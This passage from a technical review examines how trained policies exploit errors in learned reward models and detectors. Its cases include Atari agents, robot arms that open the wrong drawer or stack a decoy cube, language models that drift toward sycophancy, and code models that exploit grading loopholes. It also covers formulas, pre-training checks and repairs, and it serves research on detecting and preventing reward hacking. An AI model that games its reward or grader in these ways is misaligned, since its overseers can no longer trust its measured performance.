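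An agent can also repeat a dangerous action because it has forgotten the danger. Saunders and colleagues trained a Pong agent that was penalized for each catastrophe but not blocked from causing one. The penalty was larger than anything the agent could win in a game, but the agent kept causing catastrophes at a low, steady rate.

To find out why, they measured how often the agent under the Blocker still attempted a catastrophe. It made about 12 attempts per 1,000 games while it was learning, about 3 once its learning was stopped but it still sampled actions from its policy, and none once its learning was stopped and it always chose its most probable action. Always choosing the most probable action did not help while learning continued. During training, the probability of one catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3, even after the agent had mastered the game. The agent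 was repeatedly forgetting what it had learned, and no detector had made an error.

The table compares the cases by how directly they show that training moved a policy towards its detector's errors:

| Case | Error | What the policy did | What followed | Evidence of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocker, Road Runner | Missed deaths at the top of the screen | Waited in the corner to die and replay the level | Corrected labels cut deaths twentyfold | Strong: deaths rose once they paid |
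| Blocker, Pong | None found | Attempted catastrophes, all blocked | Agents mastered the game | None |
| Reward model, simulated hand | Evaluators mistook a hand in front of an object for a grasp | Moved between the camera and the object | OpenAI added depth cues | Good, but without figures |
| Frozen reward models, Atari | Credit for steps before the goal | Stayed on a ladder or paced below a window | No lasting exploits when comparisons continued | Strong: learned score rose as game score fell |
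| RoboReward, real arm | Full marks for the wrong object or a missed pot | Dropped corn around the rack | Robometer's rewards produced better policies | Moderate: no count of errors before and after |
| Safety critics | Unsafe states rated as safe | Continued into danger | Varied | No clear case |

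## Why does optimisation find a detector's errors?

Selecting attempts by score concentrates a detector's errors even before any learning. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts at a task and 10 succeed. A detector accepts every success and wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the failures, or about 10 of the 990. About half of the attempts it accepts are therefore failures, even though it classified 99 per cent of all attempts correctly. If 500 of the attempts had succeeded, the same detector would have accepted only 5 failures alongside them. Failures therefore make up a larger share of the accepted attempts when successes are rare, as they usually are early in training.

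Learning then makes the accepted behaviours common. Suppose the policy trains on the 20 accepted attempts until it reproduces them in equal proportion. Of its next 1,000 attempts, about 500 succeed and 500 repeat one of the accepted failures. The success rate has risen from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, but the same unchanged detector now accepts 100 per cent of failures, up from 1 per cent. Another round of selection would not help, because every attempt passes.

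This happens only if the errors are repeatable, and a learned detector's errors usually are. If the detector instead had a 1 per cent chance of accepting each failure, whatever it looked like, only about 5 of the 500 repeated failures would pass the second round, and failures would soon disappear.

### The best policy for a given score

Most training changes a policy more gradually than this, and it often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. An exact formula describes the policy that such training aims for. It uses these symbols:

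- τ is one complete attempt, from the first state to the last action.
- π₀(τ) is the probability that the starting policy produces that attempt.
- π(τ) is its probability under the new policy.
- r(τ) is the detector's score for it.
- β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty.

The aim is to maximise

average of r(τ) under π − β KL(π‖π₀)

The second term uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average, under π, of log[π(τ)/π₀(τ)]. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

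To find the maximum, define a candidate policy

π\*(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(r(τ)/β) under the starting policy, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(τ) = β log[π\*(τ)/π₀(τ)] + β log Z. If we substitute this for r(τ) in the quantity to be maximised, the π₀ terms cancel and leave

β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is at most zero, and it reaches zero only when π = π\*. So the best policy is the candidate:

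π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β)

The optimum multiplies the probability of each attempt by a factor that depends only on its score, not on whether the attempt really succeeded. 1/β measures the optimisation pressure, since a weaker penalty makes differences in score count for more. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) separates the score into a part that follows true quality and a spurious part. Because the exponential of a sum is a product, the spurious part contributes its own factor, and training favours a high spurious part in the same way as it favours high quality.

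Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what the formula implies for a whole class of outcomes, such as successes or a particular type of failure. Its new share is its old share multiplied by

(average of exp(r/β) for that outcome) / (average of exp(r/β) for all attempts)

When 1/β is small, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the multiplier is close to

1 + (mean score of the outcome − mean score of all attempts)/β

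Under weak optimisation, then, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its mean score is above the overall average.

Take an invented case with three outcomes, in which a plausible failure might be putting the wrong object in the right place. With 1/β = 2, the calculation is:

| Outcome | Starting share | Score | exp(2 × score) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 15% | 0.65 | 3.67 | 26% |
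| Plausible failure | 15% | 0.60 | 3.32 | 24% |
| Other failure | 70% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 50% |

The average score at the start is about 0.33. Successes and plausible failures both score well above that, so both become more common while other failures become rarer. Plausible failures increase even though the detector ranks the three outcomes correctly, because they only have to outscore the average attempt, and most attempts are poor.

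Shapira and colleagues tested the rule on language models that agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they compared the average scores that public reward models gave to 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Agreement had the higher average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of questions. They then generated several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As they generated more answers, the kept answer agreed with the mistake more often on questions where agreement had the higher average and less often on the others, as the rule predicts. Luo and colleagues use the same formula to predict which failures will become more common when robots train against a learned reward.

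### When failures hold the top scores

Stronger optimisation can have a very different result, depending on how the scores vary within each outcome. If every plausible failure in the invented case scores 0.60, they become more common only until the policy's average score reaches 0.60. Successes then crowd them out. But suppose one in ten of them scores 0.96 and the rest score 0.56. Their mean is still 0.60, and these are the resulting shares:

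| Pressure (1/β) | Successes, if all plausible failures score 0.60 | Plausible failures, if all score 0.60 | Successes, if one in ten scores 0.96 | Plausible failures, if one in ten scores 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 26% | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| 5 | 44% | 34% | 39% | 41% |
| 10 | 60% | 37% | 27% | 71% |
| 20 | 73% | 27% | 2% | 98% |

The two cases look the same at a pressure of 2. At a pressure of 20, the policy succeeds nearly three-quarters of the time in the first case and almost never in the second. The difference comes from failures that made up 1.5 per cent of the original attempts. In the second case, the success rate rises to about 40 per cent before it collapses, so a team that stopped checking it early would think the training was going well.

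The failures that matter can be even rarer. At a pressure of 20, a score advantage of 0.8 multiplies an attempt's probability relative to another's by about nine million. A behaviour that starts at one in a million could therefore come to dominate, and a test set of a few thousand attempts would probably not include it. The formula can't produce a behaviour whose starting probability is exactly zero, but few behaviours have zero probability under a policy that chooses actions with some randomness.

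### When can a proxy be safe to optimise?

The formula describes one detector and one starting policy. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) studied what can be guaranteed in general about a proxy, meaning any reward used in place of the true one. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies one way and the true reward ranks them the other way. If no such pair exists, a policy change that raises the proxy never lowers the true reward.

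In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms, even though the owner would prefer the latter. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the policy is a fixed list of rooms to clean.

That changes once policies can choose actions at random. Compare a robot that cleans only the attic with one that always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The first robot scores higher on the proxy (1 against 0.9), but the second has the higher true reward (1.9 against 1). Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is almost universal in environments with finitely many states and actions. When policies can choose actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks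 all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates every policy the same. The problem remains even among policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy. However, they show that less trivial unhackable proxies exist for a finite list of policies, provided that at least two of the policies behave differently.

A detector that accepts every failure with the same 1 per cent probability meets the strict condition. Its average score is 0.01 plus 0.99 times the success rate, so it ranks policies correctly. A detector whose errors depend on the scene almost certainly fails the condition and is therefore hackable, but training won't necessarily find the flaw. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", partly because it counts disagreements about policies that training would be very unlikely to reach.

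A second set of results concerns accuracy. Lukas Fluri (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, summarises work with five co-authors on whether a reward model with a low average error on its training data must produce a good policy. They measure the result by regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. If the data includes every combination of state and action, a small enough error does guarantee low regret. The average error, as a fraction of the reward's range, has to be below

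[(1 − γ)/√2] × (range of total reward / range of reward per step) × D × L

Here γ is the discount factor, D is the rarest combination's share of the data, and L is the permitted regret. The terms before D multiply to at most about 0.71. So if the rarest combination makes up one millionth of the data and the permitted regret is 0.1, the average error must be below 0.00000007. Fluri and colleagues show that their bound is within a factor of √2 of the true limit, so no guarantee of this kind could allow a much larger error.

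Conversely, they prove that if the states and actions of some bad policy make up a smaller share of the data than the permitted error, a reward model can meet the error target and still make that policy optimal. Suppose one training frame in 1,000 shows a plug lying across the socket, and a detector scores all such frames as successes but judges every other frame correctly. Its average error is 0.1 per cent, but a policy that always leaves the plug there can score as well as one that inserts it.

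Collecting different data may only change which bad policies the data covers poorly. If the permitted error is 1 per cent and there are 100 bad policies that share no combinations of state and action, the combinations used by at least one of them must make up 1 per cent of the data or less. Fluri and colleagues conclude that no choice of data is safe in that situation. Adding a KL penalty doesn't guarantee safety either. If the starting policy is unlikely enough to take certain bad actions, some reward model will pass the accuracy test and still lead the penalised policy to take them.

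### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes when language models are optimised against a learned one. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, then optimised against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

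With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold scores fitted two simple formulas:

- best-of-n: d(a − bd)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the formulas and depend on the reward model. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n gold score peaks at d = 2, and the gain is gone by d = 4. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data reduced the loss in gold score. In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty worked much like stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at a given distance. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

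Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to distribution shift. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, the reward model may continue to favour length well after it stops helping. Random noise in the scores cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and that quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be 1 point better than average. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but choosing higher scores still improves the answers.

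*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) reports similar behaviour in methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Performance deteriorated as the policy moved further from its starting point, often before training had completed one pass through the data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

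√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Moving the policy further stops helping once K passes roughly log M. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the achievable gain by only about 40 per cent.

In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best gold score followed this pattern closely, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a policy. Their theory assumes that the quality of each answer is independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. A detector that generalises well could do better than the theory predicts, but the result makes it doubtful that more data alone will make strong optimisation safe.

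### More capable agents

A more capable agent can also reach behaviour that a weaker one cannot. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed, hand-written proxy rewards in four simulated settings: traffic, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and an Atari game. They varied the size of the agents' networks and, in some settings, training length, action precision or observation quality. The more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. True reward dropped for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it dropped suddenly at a certain network size.

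In one traffic task, the true aim was to keep commutes short, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge a car onto the highway with little disruption. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway didn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed, but the passengers in the stopped car remained on the ramp.

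Gao and colleagues found no such effect of size. Their larger policy gained less from optimisation, but the two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same for both. This is compatible with the traffic result, because Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, both of which could already write fluent answers, whereas the larger networks in the traffic task learned a strategy that the smaller ones did not. Greater capability also doesn't always lower the true reward. In the Atari game, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks generally earned more of both the proxy and the true reward.

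### Do worst cases matter?

The proofs concern worst cases. Fluri and colleagues call a training dataset unsafe if even one possible reward model would fit it well and lead to a bad policy, however unlikely training is to produce that model. They acknowledge that deep learning often does better than worst-case analysis suggests. HIL-SERL's robot policies also succeeded despite training on imperfect classifiers, which shows that a detector can have errors without causing the policy to fail.

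The objection holds for the proofs, which don't establish how often exploitation happens. It is weaker against the KL formula, which describes what optimisation would do with the detector in use. Training favours undeserved high scores as well as deserved ones, so an unlucky case is more likely than one would expect from an average error rate.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) replaces the worst case with a probabilistic model, in which an agent knows its environment and finds the best policy for a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. The paper gives conditions under which that policy tends to produce worse outcomes than an untrained one, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, and an agent with suitably limited capability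 is useful. This answers part of the objection, but the agent in the model is far more capable than a robot arm learning to insert a plug.

For many robot detectors, a KL penalty also gives more protection than the worst-case results suggest. Those proofs can use reward models that give enormous scores to rare behaviour, whereas a success classifier's score is usually between 0 and 1. If the classifier scores each attempt once in that range, an outcome can become at most exp(1/β) times as common under the KL formula. When 1/β is 2, that limit is about 7.4, so a failure that starts in 0.1 per cent of attempts stays below 0.74 per cent. When 1/β is 10, the limit is about 22,000, which offers no protection against that failure. The limit also weakens if the classifier scores every step, because the total scores of two 100-step attempts can differ by up to 100.

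## Can task success rise while a policy exploits its detector?

Before training a robot with a learned reward, engineers usually measure how well the reward model separates successes from failures. During training, they watch the robot's success rate. Luo and colleagues found a case where the reward model separated successes from failures well and the success rate rose, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer much more often.

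Exploitation is easier to notice when the agent never succeeds. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent was trained on a nut-assembly task using only the scores of a general vision-language model. The scores rose during training because the model kept giving false credit, but the agent never completed the task, so its success rate would have revealed the problem.

### Opening the wrong drawer

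In the main experiment, a simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer was already partly open. Luo and colleagues counted an attempt as a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer did not open far enough and the arm pulled the upper drawer out more than 20 millimetres further. A program used the simulator's record of the drawers, which the reward models never received, to sort attempts into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures.

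The arm used a diffusion policy, a network that refines random noise in several steps into a short sequence of movements. The policy had learned from demonstrations and had never trained against a learned reward. Of 512 test attempts, it succeeded in 17.2 per cent and pulled the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent.

Each training run then used reinforcement learning over 5,040 attempts. At the end of an attempt, a frozen copy of Robometer received eight frames and the instruction, and its estimated probability of success became the reward. The control runs had the same starting policy, learning algorithm and number of attempts, but took their reward from the simulator, as the fraction of the required 54 millimetres that the middle drawer had opened. The researchers also tested the larger RoboReward model and Robometer's published recipe, which rewards progress at each step. The changes below are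 in percentage points:

| Source of reward | Runs | Change in successes | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator (control) | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 95 per cent margins of error are between three and five points, so chance could explain the small increase in the control runs but not the increase under Robometer. With three more runs for each of these two rewards included, wrong-object failures rose by 7.4 to 13.5 points in the eight Robometer runs and by at most 4.1 points in the eight control runs.

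The success rate also doesn't capture some of the damage, because an attempt counts as a success if the middle drawer opens, even if the arm also pulls out the upper one. In the Robometer runs, the arm opened both drawers in about half of the added successes, compared with about a quarter in the control runs.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different cabinet layout and a policy that had already trained against both reward models. Robometer raised successes by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8, while a simulator reward raised successes by 13.3 and left wrong-object failures about the same. They also compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after Robometer training. Out of 2,560 comparisons, 302 changed from another kind of failure to a success and 189 from another kind of failure to a wrong-object failure. Only 45 changed from a success to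 a wrong-object failure, and 50 changed the other way. Most of the new successes and new wrong-object failures therefore came from attempts that had previously failed in some other way.

The researchers then ran the policies from the first layout on a physical arm with a matching cabinet, without any further training. Each row covers 120 trials:

| Policy | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
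| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the simulator's reward | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The Robometer policies pulled the wrong drawer 14 percentage points more often than the control policies, with an interval of roughly 4 to 25 points. The increase in their success rate was less certain because its interval included zero. All the training took place in simulation, so the trials show that the behavior carries over to a real robot, but they don't show that training on a real robot would produce it.

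### What an overall accuracy score hides

Luo and colleagues used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well Robometer separated successes from failures. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation.

On the starting policy's 512 attempts, Robometer's AUROC for separating successes from failures was 0.850. It was 0.914 with wrong-object failures excluded, but 0.539, barely better than chance, when they were the only failures included.

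The overall figure is an average of the other two, weighted by how common each kind of failure is. The policy had 424 failures, of which 72 involved the wrong drawer and 352 did not, so the calculation is

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

The overall AUROC mostly reflects easy failures, such as an arm that never moves a drawer. It would still have been about 0.76 even if the detector had scored every wrong-object failure above every success.

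Something close to this happened with the second starting policy. Across 20,992 attempts from before, during and after training, the detector's AUROC was 0.813 overall but only 0.372 between successes and wrong-object failures, so wrong-drawer attempts usually scored higher than successes. Of the 16 highest-scoring attempts, 13 were wrong-object failures.

To find the cause, the researchers scored 3,584 recordings from the first layout again with different instructions:

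| Instruction given to Robometer | Mean score of successes | Mean score of wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer (the real task) | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Robometer scored every attempt close to zero when the instruction was about the cup, so it distinguishes between types of task. But it did not give higher scores to attempts that had pulled the top drawer when the instruction named that drawer. RoboReward had the same problem.

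This is surprising, because in *Robometer*'s test on a real arm, RoboReward often gave the top score when the arm moved the wrong object, while Robometer produced no false successes. The difference probably comes from how similar the objects are. Some of Robometer's training examples pair a video with the instruction for a different task and set the target progress to zero. These examples can teach a model to distinguish opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but a randomly chosen task will seldom differ from the original only in which of two matching drawers the robot should open.

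Luo and colleagues therefore recommend training reward models on hard negatives in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the scene. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) creates such examples artificially by replacing the object in front of the gripper with a different one and moving the original elsewhere.

Other reward models could have similar trouble. Liang and colleagues' videos show wrong objects, wrong destinations and other broken constraints. On a measure that weights rises and falls equally, most evaluators tracked progress in these videos less accurately than a rule that always predicts an increase. The tests used fixed recordings, so they do not show what policies would learn from the scores.

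### Why successes and wrong-object failures rise together

The KL formula explains why the success rate did not reveal the exploitation. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its mean score is higher than that of the attempts it can replace. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so it becomes more common if its mean score is higher than the average of all other attempts.

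Robometer gave the starting policy's successes a mean score of 0.64 and its wrong-object failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. The remaining failures, which made up 69 per cent of attempts, must have averaged about 0.18. Training made these low-scoring failures less common and both high-scoring outcomes more common. Wrong-object failures could increase even though Robometer scored them slightly lower than successes.

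Luo and colleagues also used the formula to estimate the size of the changes. They reweighted the 512 starting attempts in favour of higher scores until the mean score had risen as much as it did in training, then counted the outcomes:

| Source of reward | Successes, predicted | Successes, measured | Wrong-object failures, predicted | Wrong-object failures, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +9.7 | +10.0 | +7.2 | +10.2 |
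| Simulator | +14.3 | +14.5 | −2.5 | +1.9 |

The measured changes are averages over eight runs. The predictions for successes are very close, while those for wrong-object failures are three or four points too low. Reweighting can only change how often the policy repeats its existing behaviour, but training can also create new behaviour. In some other experiments the predicted sizes were much further off, so the formula is more useful for predicting the direction of a change than its size.

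According to the formula, the problem also depends on the starting policy being fairly bad, because pulling the wrong drawer scores above average only when the policy often fails in other ways that score lower. Suppose a better policy succeeded 90 per cent of the time and split the rest equally between wrong-object and other failures, with the same mean score for each outcome. The average over all attempts would then be about 0.62, slightly above the 0.61 for wrong-object failures, so weak optimisation would no longer make those failures more common.

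Stronger optimisation can make the success rate fall, as some of the smaller experiments show. The researchers froze the diffusion policy and trained only a selector, which chose one of 24 fixed noise patterns for the policy to refine. In two drawer runs with Robometer and the learning algorithm GRPO, the selector settled on the patterns with the highest scores. Successes out of 64 fell from 12 to 4 in one run and from 10 to 4 in the other, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53. The success rate would have revealed the exploitation here, although the reward model was the same.

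Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the 20 selector runs that used a learned reward. They increased in all five drawer runs with Robometer, but in none of the six with LIV, a model that scores how well the final image matches the instruction. A detector's weakness therefore depends on the task and the policy as well as the model.

### Predicting the result on a stacking task

The formula fits the drawer results, but Luo and colleagues already knew the main results when they applied it. For a stronger test, they committed to predictions for a second task before training.

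A simulated arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block. A second cube, the decoy, was either blue or a similar red. Stacking the decoy instead of the target counted as a wrong-object failure. The starting policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy, and it mostly chose a cube by its position. When the cubes were swapped, the policy largely kept picking from the same place.

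Because both outcomes come from the same choice of position, stacking the decoy mainly replaces stacking the target. The researchers therefore compared the mean scores of these two outcomes. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from the second position than from the first. Position affected the score more than the choice of cube did with the near-red decoy, but less with the blue decoy.

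| Placement | Mean score, decoy stacked | Mean score, target stacked | Prediction for wrong-object stacks | Wrong-object stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Near-red decoy first, target second | 0.52 | 0.73 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, decoy second, either near-red or blue | 0.45 | 0.67 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

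All three predictions were correct. In each placement, training on the simulator's record of success eliminated the wrong-object stacks, so the increase in the first row came from Robometer's scores.

The placement with both colours is the most informative. Stacking the near-red decoy still scored higher than stacking the target, so applying the formula to each colour separately would predict that the policy learns to stack that decoy. Luo and colleagues instead predicted that the policy would learn to stack the target, because it chose a position in much the same way for both colours and the blue decoy's low scores made the target's position better overall. After training, the policy stacked the target with either decoy present.

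The correct predictions here depended on the researchers choosing the right comparison. If they had used the average of all attempts, as in the drawer task, they would have predicted an increase in all three placements and been wrong about two. They chose the comparison before training, without hindsight, but another team could easily misjudge what its own robot's failures compete with.

The stacking task is weaker evidence that task success can rise while a policy exploits its detector. After Robometer training in the first placement, at most 31 per cent of attempts can have succeeded. In three control runs with nearly the same reward, successes fell from 24 out of 128 to 1 in two runs and rose to 29 in the third.

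### A check before training

Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check with four steps:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test scenes.
2. Label every attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Flag the reward model if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the attempts they compete with.

The check took between 120 and 512 attempts in their experiments, compared with 5,040 for one training run. A simulator can label the attempts, and on a physical robot a person can label them from video. The check would have flagged Robometer on the real arm too. In the starting policy's 120 trials there, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, higher than the 0.34 it gave successes. The average across all trials was 0.10.

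They report nine studies, including the three stacking placements. The other six include two with a modified version of Robometer's reward, called the re-rendered reward:

| Task | Reward | Mean score, wrong-object failures | Mean score, competing attempts | Flagged? | Wrong-object failures before and after | Predicted before training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | 14% → 25% | No |
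| Drawer | RoboReward | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% | Yes |
| Drawer | Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% → 25% | Yes |
| Drawer, second starting policy | Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes | 17% → 20% | No |
| Drawer | Re-rendered | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% → 16% | Yes |
| Stacking, target first, near-red decoy second | Re-rendered | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% → 0% | Yes |

In all nine studies, the flagged rewards produced more wrong-object failures than the simulator's reward, and the unflagged rewards did not. Seven of the nine predictions were made before training. That is a good record, but the studies are closely related, since they come from one research group and cover only two tasks.

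The size of the score gap is a poor predictor of damage. With Robometer, the first drawer policy had a gap of 0.29 and an increase of about 11 points, while the second had a larger gap of 0.36 but a smaller increase of about 4 points.

The timing of exploitation may be just as hard to predict from the starting policy. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs in which language models learned to write code and could exploit loopholes in the grading. The study measured how long it took for at least half of the sampled answers to use a loophole. Models that exploited loopholes more often at the start did not always reach that point sooner. The order of the problems, the number of answers per problem and the learning rate also affected the timing. These models exploited flaws in a grading program, so the comparison with robots is loose, but the result suggests that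 a check of the starting policy should take the training plan into account.

Passing the check also gives less protection when the policy is strongly optimised, because a few failures with very high scores can then matter more than the average. A team could therefore look at which attempts score highest, as well as comparing averages.

Training more gently does not solve the problem when a reward fails the check. At four successive checkpoints, the second drawer policy's wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points, and its successes by 1.1, 3.1, 6.2 and 8.4 points. Stopping at the third checkpoint would have avoided about one point of the rise in wrong-object failures but given up about a quarter of the improvement in successes.

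### Removing the credit for the wrong object

Luo and colleagues tested two ways of changing the reward. One was a small success classifier for the drawer task, trained on 384 attempts labelled by the simulator. It gave the second starting policy's wrong-object failures a mean score of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for all attempts. Training with its output as the reward raised successes by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score did no better, so most of the benefit came from the new classifier.

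The other method, the re-rendered reward, needs no outcome labels. It changes the images that Robometer receives:

1. After an attempt, the software restores the simulator's state at each of the eight frames used for scoring.
2. In each state, it returns every object that the instruction does not name to its original position, leaving the robot and the named objects where they were.
3. It draws the eight images again, and Robometer scores them with the original instruction.

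The new images show the upper drawer in its original position even if the arm has pulled it out, so most of the apparent progress disappears. They still show the middle drawer open if the arm has opened it. For the first drawer policy, the mean score fell from 0.61 to 0.19 for wrong-object failures, but only from 0.64 to 0.61 for successes.

Training on this reward raised drawer successes by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9. Training on the simulator's measurement gave almost the same results. In the stacking placement where Robometer had caused the large increase, wrong-object stacks disappeared and successes rose from 19 to 82 per cent. On the physical arm, policies trained this way in simulation pulled the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials, compared with 24.2 per cent for the original Robometer policies. Both sets of policies had about the same success rate.

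Three simpler ideas failed:

- Drawing the images again without moving any objects back left the problem in place. In the three stacking runs, the policies stacked the decoy 47, 88 and 91 times in 128 attempts. The benefit therefore came from resetting the objects and not from the second round of images.
- Giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre was too strict. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successful drawer attempts, the arm had also nudged another drawer that far. Training on this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.
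- Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" ranked most wrong-object failures above successes, because naming the top drawer raised the scores of successes.

The re-rendered reward needs a simulator that can restore a past state, move objects separately and draw new images. A camera on a physical robot cannot do this, so the method helps real robots only if they train in simulation first. Someone also has to specify which objects the instruction names. If a task required the robot to move an unnamed obstacle, putting the obstacle back could produce an impossible scene.

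Resetting the other objects also removes the evidence of any harm done to them. If the arm knocked over a cup while opening the correct drawer, the new images would show the cup upright. The method removes the reward for acting on the wrong object but does not penalise side effects. In the drawer task, the arm still pulled out the upper drawer more often. The share of all attempts, successful or not, in which this happened rose by about 5 percentage points, as it did with the simulator's reward.

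### How far the findings extend

The experiments cover two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs for each reward, and drawer trials on one physical robot. Both tasks involve choosing between similar objects, which is where Robometer was weak. Luo and colleagues also chose the first drawer layout because the starting policy occasionally succeeded there, in 3 of 8 preliminary attempts. According to their explanation, a policy with many low-scoring failures is especially likely to learn wrong-object behaviour, so the increase might be smaller in a task that the robot already performs well.

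A larger limitation is that somebody has to name the bad outcome before training. The check puts every outcome that is neither a success nor a wrong-object failure into one group, so it could miss a policy that learns to exploit a particular behaviour within that group. In the Road Runner experiment, the agent began waiting in the top corner only after 16 million frames, so before training a team would have had no name for that failure and no examples to score. More labelled attempts would help with uncommon failures, but only up to a point. A failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts has about a 60 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of 512.

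## Which repairs reduce exploitation?

Several repairs retrain the detector on failures that the policy discovers during training, since nobody can collect examples of these failures beforehand. Other repairs leave the detector's errors in place and limit how much the policy can gain from them.

### Treating the policy's own states as failures

Fu and colleagues built this feedback into a method called VICE, short for variational inverse control with events. The user supplies only examples of success, and training repeats three steps:

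1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Train a classifier, called the discriminator, to tell the success examples from these records, all of which count as failures.
3. Train the policy on a reward computed from the discriminator.

Suppose a robot arm learns to lean a book against the front edge of a shelf because the classifier gives that position a high score. Leaning books soon fill the records of the arm's attempts but never appear among the success examples, so the next classifier update lowers their score and removes the incentive to lean them.

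The trouble is that a properly shelved book also goes into the records as a failure. Let E be the share of the success examples that show a given state, and P the share of the policy's records that do. A discriminator trained on equal numbers of both has the lowest average loss when its output for that state is

D = E / (E + P)

Suppose every success example shows the same finished state. When that state makes up 1 per cent of the policy's records, it scores 0.99. At 50 per cent it scores 0.67, and at 100 per cent 0.5. A leaning book always scores 0 because no success example shows one, so its E is 0. The score of a real success falls as the policy improves, but it stays above the score of any failure that the examples exclude.

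VICE allows for this decline by building the policy's own action probability, π, into the discriminator:

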